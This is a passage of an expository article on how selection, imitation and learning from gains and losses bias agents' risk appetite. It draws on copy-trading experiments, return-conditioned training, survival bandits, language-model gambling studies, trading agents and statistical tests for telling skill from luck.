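The population therefore moves towards the safe action. The difference of 0.10 is the $10 difference in average payoff divided by the $100 range. Schlag proves that a rule based on this limited information can avoid lowering expected payoffs in every such situation only if it imitates and its net switching is proportional to the payoff difference. The rule also needs known limits on the payoffs, since otherwise the switching probabilities could exceed 1.

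Proportional imitation removes the bias towards frequent wins, but it favours the strategy with the highest expected payoff. A large population will therefore still drift towards staking everything if it compares bankrolls in dollars after ten rounds with the coin, but towards staking 25% if it compares the logarithms of those bankrolls.

Schlag's rule also assumes that each person sees someone at random, or at least that in any pair, each person is as likely to see the other. A ranked list breaks this assumption, since everyone sees the same few winners.

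### Copying traders from a ranked list

Online copy-trading platforms let users copy another person's trades automatically, and usually rank traders by past returns. In *Copy Trading*, Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2020) tested in the laboratory whether such platforms make people take more risk. The participants were 176 people from a student subject pool in Heidelberg.

Each person first chose one of four lotteries, which gave a measure of their risk aversion. They then chose one of four assets, each starting at a price of 100, and could sell at any time during the next 40 periods. The online appendix by Apesteguia and colleagues gives the odds:

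| Asset | Change each period | Chance each period of a crash to 50 |
|---|---|---|
| A | none | none |
| B | up 5% or down 4% | none |
| C | up 5.5% or down 3% | 1% |
| D | up 10% or down 3% | 4% |

Someone who holds asset D to the end has only a 20% chance of avoiding a crash. D's average final price is about 118, compared with 122 for B and 127 for C, but its best runs reach much higher prices than the other assets can. Participants knew all the odds and could simulate the assets as often as they liked before choosing.

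Everyone then made the choice a second time, under one of three conditions. A baseline group of 80 repeated the task. Another 48 people first saw a list of the baseline group's earlier choices and profits, with the highest earners at the top. The last 48 saw the same list and could also click a button to copy someone on it. A copier would receive whatever that person had earned in their second attempt, which the copier couldn't see.

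In the baseline group, 32.5% chose asset D the second time, compared with 48% of those who saw the list without a copy button. Apesteguia and colleagues counted people who copied someone with a record of choosing D as having chosen it themselves, which put the share in the group with the button at 65%. Only one of those 48 people had chosen the riskiest lottery at the start.

Seventeen of the 48 participants used the button. Of these, 12 copied the top earner and 15 copied someone who had held asset D. The more risk-averse participants were more likely to copy, so those who copied tended to be the people least suited to asset D. Looking only at the top of the list may have contributed. In the group with the button, 29% looked only at the top five names, compared with 4% of the group without it.

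The copying group had the highest average earnings. The top earner, whom most of the copiers had chosen, unexpectedly switched to the moderate asset B for the second attempt and did fairly well. Apesteguia and colleagues rightly don't count this in favour of copying, because the copiers couldn't have known about the switch in advance. The switch does show another weakness of copying by rank, since a past result may be little help in predicting what the copied trader will do next.

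The experiment used students and a single kind of list, and other studies don't all agree. Apesteguia and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which seeing other traders led to less risky portfolios, perhaps because it also showed people what would have happened if events had gone differently. Still, their data from real platforms suggest that copying is concentrated on very few people. In May 2018, eToro ranked about 194,000 users, of whom only about 2,400 had any copiers. The most popular 5% of those 2,400 accounted for 93% of all copying. This makes copying a contest among a very large group, in which the chance of an exceptionally good result matters most.

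### Training on the highest-return runs

A developer can also select runs instead of agents, by keeping records of past runs with high returns and training a model to imitate them. A related method, the Decision Transformer, trains on all the runs, each labelled with its return. When the developer then specifies a high return, the model takes the actions that usually preceded one in the data.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, explain why both approaches fail when outcomes are random. Their simplest example has three actions. One always pays 1, and the other two are gambles that lose money on average. One of the gambles pays 1 half the time and has an average of −2.5. If the data contain each action equally often, a third of the runs that earned exactly 1 came from this gamble. A model asked for a return of 1 will therefore gamble a third of the time, and its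 average return is

⅓ × (−2.5) + ⅔ × 1 ≈ −0.17.

More data can't help, because the proportions stay the same. The filtered data leave out the runs in which the same gamble lost.

In the coin example, this distorts what a model learns. Suppose the developer trains it on the ten-round runs that ended with at least $369. The agents staked everything in all of these runs, and the coin landed heads in 74% of the rounds. Staking everything would be right for a coin with a 74% chance of heads, since the Kelly fraction would be over 100%. The model therefore learns a stake that is too large for the actual coin.

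Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a model trained this way can reliably reach a target only if knowing that a run reached it reveals nothing about the environment's random outcomes. A high return fails this test, because it is evidence of luck. Their remedy, ESPER, has three steps:

1. A neural network sorts the runs into groups. Training pushes it to choose groups that reveal how the agent behaved but don't help a second network predict what the environment will do next.
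2. Each run's own return is replaced by an estimate of the average return of its group.
3. A model learns to choose actions given the situation and that average.

In the three-action example, a model that conditioned on raw returns averaged −0.02 at best, while ESPER earned the full 1.0. In a simplified version of the sliding-tile game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, the raw-return model scored 0.57 and ESPER scored 0.81. Conservative Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action instead of imitating good runs, scored 1.0 and 0.70 on the same two tasks. The raw-return model did no better on 2048 when trained on all five million steps of data than when trained on 5% of them. ESPER needs a decent model of the environment, and its training can be sensitive to the settings.

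It also optimizes for average return, so with the coin it would lead the model to stake everything unless the developer measured returns in logarithms.

Language-model developers often use a similar filter called best-of-n or rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The model makes several attempts at each task, and the developer trains it on the highest-scoring one. This works well for mathematics problems, where a correct solution will still be correct next time, but less well for bets, because a bet that won once may lose the next time.

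For bets, this procedure is Dekel and Scotchmer's contest with groups of n. Suppose a model stakes everything in half of its attempts and 25% in the other half. If the developer keeps the best of 16 ten-round attempts, the model stakes everything in 81% of the training examples. If the model then imitates those proportions and the developer repeats the process, this share rises to about 96%. Keeping the best of two would have moved the model slightly towards caution, so a developer who raises n to get better examples can instead push the model strongly towards staking everything, and so towards ruin.

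With a simulator, the developer can score the decision rather than the outcome of a single run. They replay each attempt's stake 100 times with new tosses, average the results, and then choose the best of the 16. They have to average the logarithm of the final bankroll, because if they averaged dollars they would still choose the all-in stake almost every time.

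## Letting an agent learn from its own gains and losses

An agent can also adjust its risk appetite using its own results, without being compared with other agents. Selection among agents favours the lucky and the bold, but learning from its own results can make an agent too cautious, because after a bad experience it may stop collecting the evidence that would correct its view.

### Why a learner can end up too cautious

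Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid won't sit on a cold one either. They argue that people and organisations can look averse to risk simply because they repeat what worked and drop what failed.

Suppose an agent can bet one unit at even odds, with a 55% chance of winning, or do nothing. It stops betting for good as soon as its total winnings fall below zero. By the gambler's ruin formula, the chance of this is 0.45/0.55, or about 82%. So about four in five of these agents abandon a profitable bet, and because they stop betting, they never learn that it was profitable. More than half of those who quit do so after losing their first bet.

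Slower learning helps. If agents have to finish 100 bets before the rule applies, only about 28% ever give up. But the delay increases losses when the bet is bad. With a 45% chance of winning, an agent that can quit at any time loses one unit, while an agent that has to finish 100 bets loses about 11 on average. Denrell and March describe the same trade-off, in which slower or less precise learning makes a learner more willing to try risky and new things, but also more likely to stick with bad ones.

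The effect can occur even if the agent only tries an option less often after bad results. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2020) gives an example in which a learner tries an option twice, with payoffs normally distributed around zero. If the first two results average above zero, the learner tries the option ten more times, and otherwise only once more. A first average of +1 shrinks to an expected 1/6 after ten more results, but a first average of −1 recovers only to an expected −2/3 after one more. About 59% of these learners end up with a negative average for an option whose true average is zero.

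This is a reason for a betting agent to reduce its stakes after losses rather than place fewer bets. If it halves its stakes but keeps placing the same bets, it sees as many results as before. If it also records the result per dollar staked and counts every bet equally, its estimate of the odds doesn't have this bias. A trading agent may also be able to look up what happened to a share after selling it.

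### Symmetric bets and rare losses

Denrell showed in 2007 that even a learner with the best possible policy may become cautious and prefer a sure thing to a symmetric gamble with the same expected value.

In a simple example, half of all agents have a bet that wins 60% of the time at even odds, and the other half have one that wins 40% of the time. No agent knows which bet it has, and each values money 10% less for every round it must wait. The policy with the highest expected value is to keep betting until losses outnumber wins by two, then stop for good. Every agent with the bad bet eventually stops, and so do 44% of those with the good one, leaving 28% of all agents still betting. None of these agents dislikes risk, but a tester who looked only at their choices would find that most of them refuse to gamble.

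Denrell's 2007 analysis also found that negative skew can reverse the effect and make a learner risk-seeking. To see why, take three bets that are all worth zero on average, and let the agent stop as soon as its total winnings are negative:

| Bet | Agents still betting after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| gain $1 or lose $1, with equal chances | 25% |
| gain $19 with a 5% chance, otherwise lose $1 | 5% |
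| gain $1 with a 95% chance, otherwise lose $19 | 60% |

Most agents taking the last bet haven't seen its loss yet. If the loss is $25 instead of $19, the bet loses 30 cents a round on average, but the same 60% of agents are still betting after ten rounds.

The remedies for the hot stove effect can make this worse. Suppose an agent remembers only the last ten rounds and can see how the bet turned out even when it didn't take it. It takes the $25 version whenever those ten rounds contain no loss, which is about 60% of the time, and more experience doesn't change this. A developer who wants to predict whether learning will raise or lower an agent's risk appetite therefore has to know something about how the possible gains and losses of its bets are distributed, including losses that may not appear in its record.

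### When ruin ends the learning

In these examples the agent can lose money but can always afford another try. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) removes that assumption. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown odds, and must divide its rounds between exploring the options and exploiting the one that looks best. In the survival version, the agent has a bankroll B. Each round adds or subtracts at most one unit, and the agent must stop when the bankroll reaches zero.

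Researchers judge bandit policies by their regret, the shortfall from what the best policy for the actual odds would have earned. In the ordinary problem, good policies have sublinear regret, meaning the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Riou and colleagues prove that no policy achieves this for every set of odds if the agent can go broke.

Suppose an agent has one unit left and can bet at even odds on A or B. One of them wins 60% of the time and the other 40%, but the agent doesn't know which is which.

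1. If it starts with the better option and stays with it, it has a 1 in 3 chance of never going broke.
2. If it starts with the worse option, it has a 60% chance of going broke immediately. If it wins, it has two units, and even perfect play from then on gives it only a 5 in 9 chance of surviving. Its overall chance is 0.4 × 5/9, or 22%.
3. A survivor gains about 0.2 units a round. Over 10,000 rounds, the expected gain is about 667 units after the right start and at most about 444 after the wrong one.

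The gap grows in proportion to the number of rounds, because an agent that goes broke misses all the later ones. A policy that always starts with A does badly when B is better, and vice versa. Choosing at random halves the gap, but the gap then exists whichever option is better.

Early exploration is therefore far riskier than in the ordinary problem, where an agent that chooses badly in round one loses a unit or two and has thousands of rounds to recover it. Riou and colleagues recommend that the agent first exploit whatever looks good, explore once it has built up a reserve, and then exploit again.

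The best option for survival can also differ from the one with the highest average gain. Suppose one option gains a unit 20% of the time, loses one 5% of the time and otherwise does nothing. Another gains a unit 60% of the time and loses one 40% of the time. The second has the higher average, 0.20 units against 0.15, but an agent that starts with five units has a 13% chance of eventually going broke on it, compared with 0.1% on the first. The agent should play the first option while it is poor and switch to the second once it is rich. Gains can therefore justify a higher risk appetite, since a larger bankroll can absorb more losses whether it came from skill or luck.

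Riou and colleagues also find a lower bound on the chance of ruin. Divide the bankroll among the options in any proportions α₁, α₂ and so on, which add up to 1. Let pₖ be the chance that option k gains a unit and qₖ the chance that it loses one. The bound is

∏ₖ min(1, (qₖ/pₖ)^(αₖB)).

Each factor is the chance that an agent playing only option k would eventually lose that option's share of the bankroll. If a policy's chance of ruin is below the product of these factors for some odds, it must be above the product for other odds.

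With ten units, an equal split, and options that win 60% and 40% of the time, the chance of ruin is the product (2/3)⁵ × 1, or 13%. An agent that knew which option was better would have a 1.7% chance of ruin. An agent that suspects A is better could set aside eight units for A and two for B. Its chance of ruin is then 3.9% if it is right and 44% if it is wrong.

Some policies reach the bound exactly by giving each option its own share of the bankroll and dropping the option when that share is gone. This favors survival but leaves some of the hot stove effect, because a good option that starts badly is never tried again. Riou and colleagues' final algorithm reduces this problem by exploring again, with larger shares, each time the bankroll has grown by a set amount.

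Veroutis and Godin (2024), in *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods*, tested a more practical approach in simulation. Their agent estimates each option's value by redrawing at random from the rewards it has seen so far, playing out the remaining rounds 100 times, and subtracting a penalty λ for each simulated ruin. They ran each policy 1,000 times, with eight options and 500 rounds:

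| Policy | Runs that survived | Average final bankroll, from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| standard bandit algorithm (UCB) | 19.5% | 0.81 |
| simulates ruin, no extra penalty | 34.6% | 1.49 |
| simulates ruin, λ = 100 | 73.6% | 1.84 |
| simulates ruin, λ = 1,000 | 74.6% | 1.74 |

UCB favours options with high past averages or few past trials, and ignores the bankroll. Replacing it with a policy that avoids ruin more than doubled the average final bankroll, so caution increased profits, up to a point. However, the payoffs in this test followed a normal distribution, and the agent could only simulate losses of sizes it had already seen. With a bet like the one that gains $1 and occasionally loses $25, it would not simulate a large loss until it had suffered one.

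### How language models react to wins and losses

Unlike the learners described so far, which follow fixed rules, a language model that reads its own results can respond to them in ways nobody specified. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, had six models play a simulated slot machine that paid three times the bet 30% of the time. The models started with $100 and could stop at any time. Each dollar bet lost 10 cents on average, so the best decision was never to play.

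In half the games the stake was fixed at $10. In the other half the model could bet anything from $5 to $100. Lee and colleagues crossed this with 32 prompts and ran each combination 50 times per model:

| Model | Bankrupt, fixed bets | Bankrupt, variable bets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72% |
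| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5% |

With variable bets, the share of the balance that the models staked rose by an average of 58% after a loss and 28% after a win. These figures are weaker evidence of loss-chasing than they look, for two reasons. First, a loss shrinks the balance, so the share rises even if the bet stays the same. An agent that bets $20 from a balance of $100 stakes 20%, and if it loses and bets $20 again, it stakes 25% of the remaining $80, a rise of a quarter. Second, Lee and colleagues counted every fall in the share as zero, so a model that was equally likely to double or halve its share would show an average rise of 50%. They acknowledge the first problem and treat the measure as one of exposure to risk after a loss.

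Variable betting gave the models both the freedom to choose and a much wider range of bets, and either could have caused the jump in bankruptcies. To separate the two, Lee and colleagues set the same maximum bet for two groups, one that had to stake the maximum every round and one that could stake any amount up to it. Averaged over three models, the group with a choice went bankrupt more often at every maximum, by 7 percentage points at $10 and 45 at $70, even though it placed smaller bets.

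A further experiment with Llama 3.1 added one freedom at a time:

| What the model could choose | Bankrupt |
|---|---|
| no choice, $70 every round | 2% |
| one stake at the start, up to $70 | 5% |
| a new stake every round, up to $70 | 85% |
| a new stake every round, up to the whole balance | 80% |

So the wider range added nothing, and nearly all the danger came from being able to choose again after a loss. Lee and colleagues conclude that models chase losses when they make this choice. Much of the evidence also fits a simpler explanation, that models able to bet less played longer, which is enough to go broke in a losing game. A model facing another $70 bet usually quit after its first loss, while one that could bet less played about 16 rounds on average. When Lee and colleagues compared games only up to the same total amount staked, the gap shrank a lot but remained in the same direction.

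The prompts mattered as much as the betting rules. Each prompt combined up to five additions to a plain description of the game: an instruction to set your own target, an instruction to maximise your reward, an instruction to look for hidden patterns, the payout, and the chance of winning. When four models could vary their bets, their bankruptcy rate rose from 11.5% with none of these additions to 59% with all five. The first two additions accounted for most of the increase. Among prompts with the same number of additions, those that stated both the payout and the chance of winning had bankruptcy rates five to eight percentage points lower. An explicit instruction to maximise expected value narrowed the gap between fixed and variable betting in every model that had such a gap, while an instruction to maximise the final balance didn't.

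A second game offered a safe exit and three gambles that each lost money on average. Telling the models to set their own target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%. By a strict count, the models that set targets raised them during play in 25% to 37% of games. If a developer asks an agent to choose a profit goal, the agent may keep raising the goal instead of stopping when it reaches it.

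All six models are small or old by now, and Mikaelson and colleagues found that newer ones tend to be closer to risk-neutral in hypothetical choices. Losses also don't always make models bolder. In the betting benchmark KellyBench, some runs cut their stakes after losing. Nor does the slot machine test how a model behaves when it has a real edge and should keep betting the same fraction of its bankroll after a loss.

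### Agents built to adjust themselves

Some developers design agents to adjust their risk appetite in response to results. The trading agent in *FinMem* has an adaptive setting that switches its instructions from risk-seeking to risk-averse when its cumulative return over a short period, such as three days, falls below zero, and switches them back when the return recovers. The developers intended this to protect against long downturns.

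Three days is far too short to learn anything about the agent's edge, so the switch responds almost entirely to luck. An agent that stakes a quarter of its bankroll on the coin that adds 50% to the stake or takes 40% of it loses money over three tosses exactly half the time. A trading strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1, which most investors would be happy with, loses money in about 46% of three-day periods, compared with about 50% for a strategy with no edge.

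The protection also fails against negative skew. The days before a rare large loss are usually profitable, so the agent will usually be in its risk-seeking setting when the loss comes. Its record is also unlikely to include an earlier loss of that kind. FinMem says that six months to a year of daily data is enough to train the agent, but a crash that happens once every five years on average has only a 10% to 18% chance of falling within such a period.

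EvolveTrade makes broader changes. Its second model rewrites the agent's instructions every five trading days, including how the agent checks evidence and controls risk. Kim and colleagues tested it on 15 large American shares plus cash, in six separate months, with three runs in each. They compared it with four other language-model agents and six simple trading rules. The table shows returns for EvolveTrade, for an agent with the same tools but fixed instructions, and for holding all 15 shares in equal amounts:

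| Month | EvolveTrade | Fixed instructions | Equal holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | +5.1% | +3.3% | +4.1% |
| April 2025 | −6.6% | −4.7% | −2.5% |
| September 2025 | +6.8% | +4.9% | +5.8% |
| November 2025 | −1.1% | −2.2% | +0.1% |
| February 2026 | +2.9% | +2.3% | +0.2% |
| April 2026 | +3.7% | +4.7% | +9.2% |
| Average | +1.8% | +1.4% | +2.8% |

EvolveTrade beat the fixed agent, which didn't learn, in four months out of six, and also in a longer test of 50 trading days, by 10.6% to 8.9%. But on average it earned less than buying and holding the shares would have. In its worst month, April 2025, when the market fell sharply and then recovered, it lost more than the fixed agent.

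The average return clearly depended on how often the second model rewrote the instructions. Over the three months of 2025 that Kim and colleagues used for this comparison, it was 0.2% with daily rewriting, 1.0% with rewriting every three days, 1.8% every five days and 1.5% every seven. They suggest that daily rewriting overreacts to noise, as one would expect. The five-day interval, which did best, was also the one used in the main results for these months, so part of its lead may be luck.

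In the most encouraging case, the agent with rewritten instructions had cut its holding of the chipmaker Nvidia to 2.9% of its portfolio by 24 January 2025, while the agent with fixed instructions held 10.7%. Nvidia's shares fell 17% on the next trading day. This shows that learning from results can reduce a concentrated risk before it does harm, but it is a single event that the researchers picked out afterwards.

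These tests were unlikely to reveal a risk of ruin. The agent couldn't borrow or bet on falling prices, and it spread its money over large companies, so even in April 2025 its largest drawdown was about 9%. The three runs in each month faced the same market, so repeating them didn't add chances to see a rare disaster. If a disaster strikes one month in a hundred, six months of testing had only about a 6% chance of including one. Each test window lasted about four weeks, so only about three rewrites of the instructions in each could affect a trade, too few to show whether the agent's risk appetite would drift over a year.

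### Feedback about risk instead of profit

An agent can also learn from reports on the risks it took. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, 2026) describes TradeArena, a test environment in which a separate program reviews every trade an agent proposes and reduces or blocks those that break its limits. Five models each made 52 weekly decisions about an American share index, bitcoin and ether, under three conditions. The models received true reports of their blocked trades, broken limits and trading costs in the first condition, placebo reports with the same layout but invented figures in the second, and no reports in the third.

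| Model | Return, true reports | Return, placebo | Return, no reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −23% | −31% | −31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −31% | −21% | −25% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −13% | −27% | −31% |
| GLM-5 | −31% | −31% | −29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17% | −27% | −27% |

Three of the models had smaller losses with true reports, and the other two had slightly or clearly larger ones. Xue puts more weight on how far each model's proposed positions differed from what the risk program allowed. By the last quarter of the year, this gap was smallest with true reports for every model except Kimi K2.5, which had the best return.

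However, each cell in the table is a single run, and results may vary a lot between runs. In Xue's second experiment, Gemini returned −20% with true reports, compared with −31% in the first. If the two runs used the same set-up, chance alone can produce differences as large as most of those in the table.

Xue also reports that models proposed smaller positions in the week after the program cut or blocked a trade. Some of this drop would happen without learning, because the program steps in when positions are unusually large, and positions the next week are likely to be closer to normal. Over the year, proposed positions shrank in all 15 runs, including those in which the models saw no reports.

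These runs, unlike the EvolveTrade tests, included losses that many owners would count as ruin. In 12 of the 15 runs, the bankroll fell more than 30% from its peak, although the risk program was active throughout. The program limited the size of each position, which doesn't prevent a long series of moderate losses.

In the second experiment, Xue gave three of the models false reports of severe problems while their accounts were in reasonable shape. By the end of the year, all three were proposing smaller positions than they had with true reports, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had each lost about nine percentage points more. Whoever writes the reports can therefore shift the agent's risk appetite, even with false ones. A developer who uses such feedback should generate it directly from the account's records and keep the agent from editing it.

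## Telling skill from luck and from losses that have not happened yet

Accurate account records can make an agent with no edge look excellent. Suppose an agent starts with $100 and each month either gains 5% or loses everything. At fair odds, the gain has a probability of 1/1.05, or 95.2%, so the expected bankroll stays at $100 however long the agent plays. The chance of twelve gains in a row is 1/1.05¹², or 56%, so more than half of these agents finish the year with about $180 and no losing month. From those returns alone, nobody could tell them apart from agents that really earn 5% a month.

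### How to imitate a skilled agent

*The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) shows that a fund manager with no skill can imitate any series of good returns in this way. Suppose the manager has w dollars and wants to multiply them by x this period.

1. The manager picks a market event with a probability of 1 − 1/x and sells contracts that each pay $1 if it happens. The fair price of a contract is 1 − 1/x dollars.
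2. Selling xw contracts brings in xw − w dollars. Together with the original w, the manager now holds xw dollars, exactly enough to pay every buyer.
3. If the event doesn't happen, the manager keeps xw. If it does, the buyers take everything.

To gain 5% on $100, the manager sells 105 contracts at 4.76 cents each and collects $5. Over many periods, the chance of imitating a series of returns that multiplies the bankroll by X in total is 1/X. Only the total matters, so asking for daily reports instead of yearly ones doesn't make the imitator any easier to catch. Foster and Young give the chance that an imitator gets through a number of years without a crash:

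| Return above the benchmark, per year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |

An agent can do much the same thing without options and without meaning to deceive anyone. Suppose it starts each month with $100 and bets $5 at a time on a fair coin at even odds until it is up $5 or broke. It reaches the $5 target in 20 months out of 21, or 95.2%, by the gambler's ruin calculation, and makes an average of 20 bets a month. Its monthly totals wouldn't show how far down it went before reaching the target, though a log of every bet would.

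Foster and Young were mainly interested in pay. Their example is a manager called Oz, who runs a $100 million fund for the usual fee of 2% of the money plus 20% of any return above the benchmark. Each year, Oz sells contracts on an event that has a 10% chance of happening. He has a 59% chance of closing the fund after five years without a crash, and his expected fees exceed $19 million.

Postponing Oz's pay doesn't help much, because he still has a good chance of reaching the payday. Making him invest in the fund doesn't help either, because his bets are fair and cost him nothing on average. Penalties also fail to screen out imitators, at least if they are risk-neutral. Suppose a manager has to deposit $10 and forfeits it if the fund crashes within twelve periods. A skilled manager who can earn 5% a period could turn that $10 into $17.96 privately, so he won't run the fund for a fee below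 $7.96. At that fee, an imitator has a 56% chance of gaining $7.96 and a 44% chance of losing $10, so he breaks even on average. Any higher fee attracts them both.

Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, conclude that unskilled managers can game any pay scheme meant to reward superior performance, even one that claws back past bonuses. Their argument about penalties only partly applies to AI agents, because a skilled human can refuse a harsh contract and trade privately, but an agent in training can't. A developer can therefore make the penalty for ruin as large as they like, but it has no effect until a ruin occurs in the training runs.

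Running many copies helps tell skill from luck if they face separate events. The average bankroll of 100 imitators, counting the ruined ones as zero, will probably be within about $9 of the original $100, which shows that they have no edge. But if all 100 bet on the same events, there is a 56% chance that they all have a perfect year.

### A fund that sells insurance against market falls

Anyone can follow a version of this strategy in real markets by selling put options, which pay the buyer if prices fall below a set level. The economics blog Econbrowser describes one on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, when the index was at about 1,250. The option cost about $750 and paid $100 for every point the index was below 1,150 on a set date. The seller keeps the $750 if the index is above 1,150 on that date, but owes $15,000 if it has fallen 20%, to 1,000.

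Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, calculated how a hypothetical fund that sold such options would have performed at actual market prices from 1992 to 1999. The fund, which Lo named Capital Decimation Partners, each month sold options that would pay out if the index fell more than about 7% within at most three months.

| 1992 to 1999 | Option-selling fund | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
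| Standard deviation of monthly returns | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Losing months, out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Total return | 2,721% | 367% |
| Annual Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |

The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the safe interest rate, divided by the standard deviation of returns. The fund's ratio is about 0.56 for monthly returns, and multiplying by √12 gives the annual figure of 1.94. By this measure, selling insurance was twice as good as owning the shares.

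The record does contain a warning, because the fund lost 32% in August and September 1998 while the index lost 14%. The fund then gained 27% in October and 23% in November and finished the year up 87%, so a developer who looked only at yearly results would have missed this loss. The index never fell by more than 8.9% in a month during those eight years, so the record doesn't show how the fund would have fared in a crash like that of October 1987.

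Foster and Young cite evidence that many hedge funds that invest in shares have returns like those of someone selling such options. They add that this doesn't prove the managers are doing it deliberately.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent has completed n independent runs without ruin. If its chance of ruin is p per run, it had a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of producing such a clean record. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

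p ≈ 3/n,

because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean runs so far | Upper bound on the chance of ruin per run | Chance of ruin in the next 100 runs, at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | nearly 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3% |

After 300 clean runs, the owner still can't rule out about a 1% chance of ruin per run, and an agent with that chance would more likely than not be ruined within the next 100 runs. To get the last column below 1%, the owner would need about 30,000 clean runs.

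The bound is a pessimistic figure, not a best guess. An owner may have good reasons, such as a hard limit on every stake, to believe the real chance is far lower, but those reasons come from outside the record.

The runs also have to be independent, and conditions have to stay the same, so 300 copies of an agent trading through the same calm month don't count as 300 runs.

Measuring a rare risk takes even longer than finding an upper limit for it. Lo considers an event with a true annual probability of 5%. Estimating that probability with a standard error of one percentage point requires 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² = 475 years of data.

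### The best of many candidates

Even without hidden losses, a developer who tries enough agents will find one with an impressive record. Lo calculates that if none has any skill and their scores follow a normal distribution, the best of five would score 1.16 standard deviations above average and the best of 30 would score 2.04 above. The best of 100 would score about 2.5 above.

After one year of daily trading, luck alone gives the annual Sharpe ratio a standard deviation of about 1. The best of 100 agents with no skill will therefore show a Sharpe ratio of about 2.5, higher than that of Lo's option seller.

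Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, offer a correction. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), which applies it to AI trading models, sets out the calculation. First, find the Sharpe ratio that the best of N skill-less candidates would reach on average:

SR₀ = σ [(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))].

Here σ is the standard deviation of the Sharpe estimates, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. Then compare the winner's Sharpe ratio, SR, with SR₀ instead of with zero:

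DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃SR + (γ₄ − 1)SR²/4) ),

where T is the number of returns, γ₃ is their skewness and γ₄ is their kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are (3 for a normal distribution). The result is a probability, and values close to 1 are evidence of skill.

For example, an agent might have a Sharpe ratio of 0.16 a day, or about 2.5 a year, over 252 days of normally distributed returns. If it was the only candidate, SR₀ is zero and the formula gives 99.4%. If it was the best of 100, the formula gives 50%, because SR₀ is also about 0.16, the Sharpe ratio one would expect the luckiest of 100 to reach by chance.

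*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* reports 545 logged trials and 139 days of test data. These give a daily SR₀ of 0.26, or more than 4 annualized, and none of the paper's strategies came close to that.

The calculation must count everything the developer tried, including prompts and settings dropped early. This is hard when an agent does the searching. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026) describes an automated system that accepts any strategy whose average return is at least three standard errors above zero, however many it has tried. If such a system tests 1,000 independent strategies that have no skill, there is a 74% chance that at least one passes. *VST* (2026) reports a median Sharpe ratio of 0.71 for the best 20 of 852 candidate portfolios, and warns that the size of the search inflated it. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) proposes that the system itself log every trial, so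 that nobody has to reconstruct the count later.

Candidates are often variations on one model. When they are, 100 candidates provide fewer than 100 independent chances of a lucky result. The formula for SR₀ assumes independent trials, so it may then give too high a threshold. Pav (2019) tests methods for judging the best of several correlated assets.

Deflation does little to correct for hidden losses. Negative skew makes the formula's denominator larger, which lowers the result. If the lone agent above had a measured skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 20, its 99.4% would fall to 97.7%. But the formula can only use skew that has shown up in the returns, so it makes no deduction for a large loss that hasn't happened yet.

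### A test that allows for hidden losses

Foster, Stine and Young (2008), in *A Martingale Test for Alpha*, propose a test for alpha, the extra return that comes from a manager's skill. The test works whatever the distribution of returns. It tracks the agent's relative wealth, which is its bankroll divided by what the same starting money would have become in a benchmark, such as a share index. Relative wealth starts at 1. If it ever reaches 20, a developer can reject the idea that the agent has no edge, with at most a 5% chance of being wrong.

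The reason is Ville's inequality, which applies to any quantity that is never negative and has no tendency to rise:

1. If the agent has no edge, the expected value of its relative wealth next period equals its value now. (Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.)
2. Imagine that the agent switches to the benchmark as soon as its relative wealth reaches 20. Switching can't create an edge, so the expected value is still 1 at any later date.
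3. The rest works like the proof of Lundberg's inequality. If more than 5% of runs had reached 20 by that date, they alone would raise the average above 1.

This holds for any date, so the developer can check after every round and stop when the agent passes.

The imitator that gains 5% a period has a relative wealth of only 1.8 after twelve perfect periods. It passes the test in period 62, when its relative wealth rises from 19.6 (1.05⁶¹) to 20.6 (1.05⁶²). By then, only 4.9% of imitators have survived. The test can't be much more lenient, because a lower bar would let more imitators pass.

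*A Markov Test for Alpha* (Foster, Stine and Young, 2011) shows how badly the standard t-test can do, using a hypothetical "Piggyback Fund". The fund holds the S&P 500 and adds 2% every six months by selling options, with about a 2% chance of bankruptcy each time. By the t-test, which compares the average extra return with its variability, a fund with no edge had less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so well. By the paper's own test, which uses only the final relative wealth, the chance was 14%. A subtler version of the fund adds about 0.33% a month, with a little random variation so that its returns look normal. Even after 25 years without a bankruptcy, the paper's test puts the chance that a fund with no edge would do as well at 37%.

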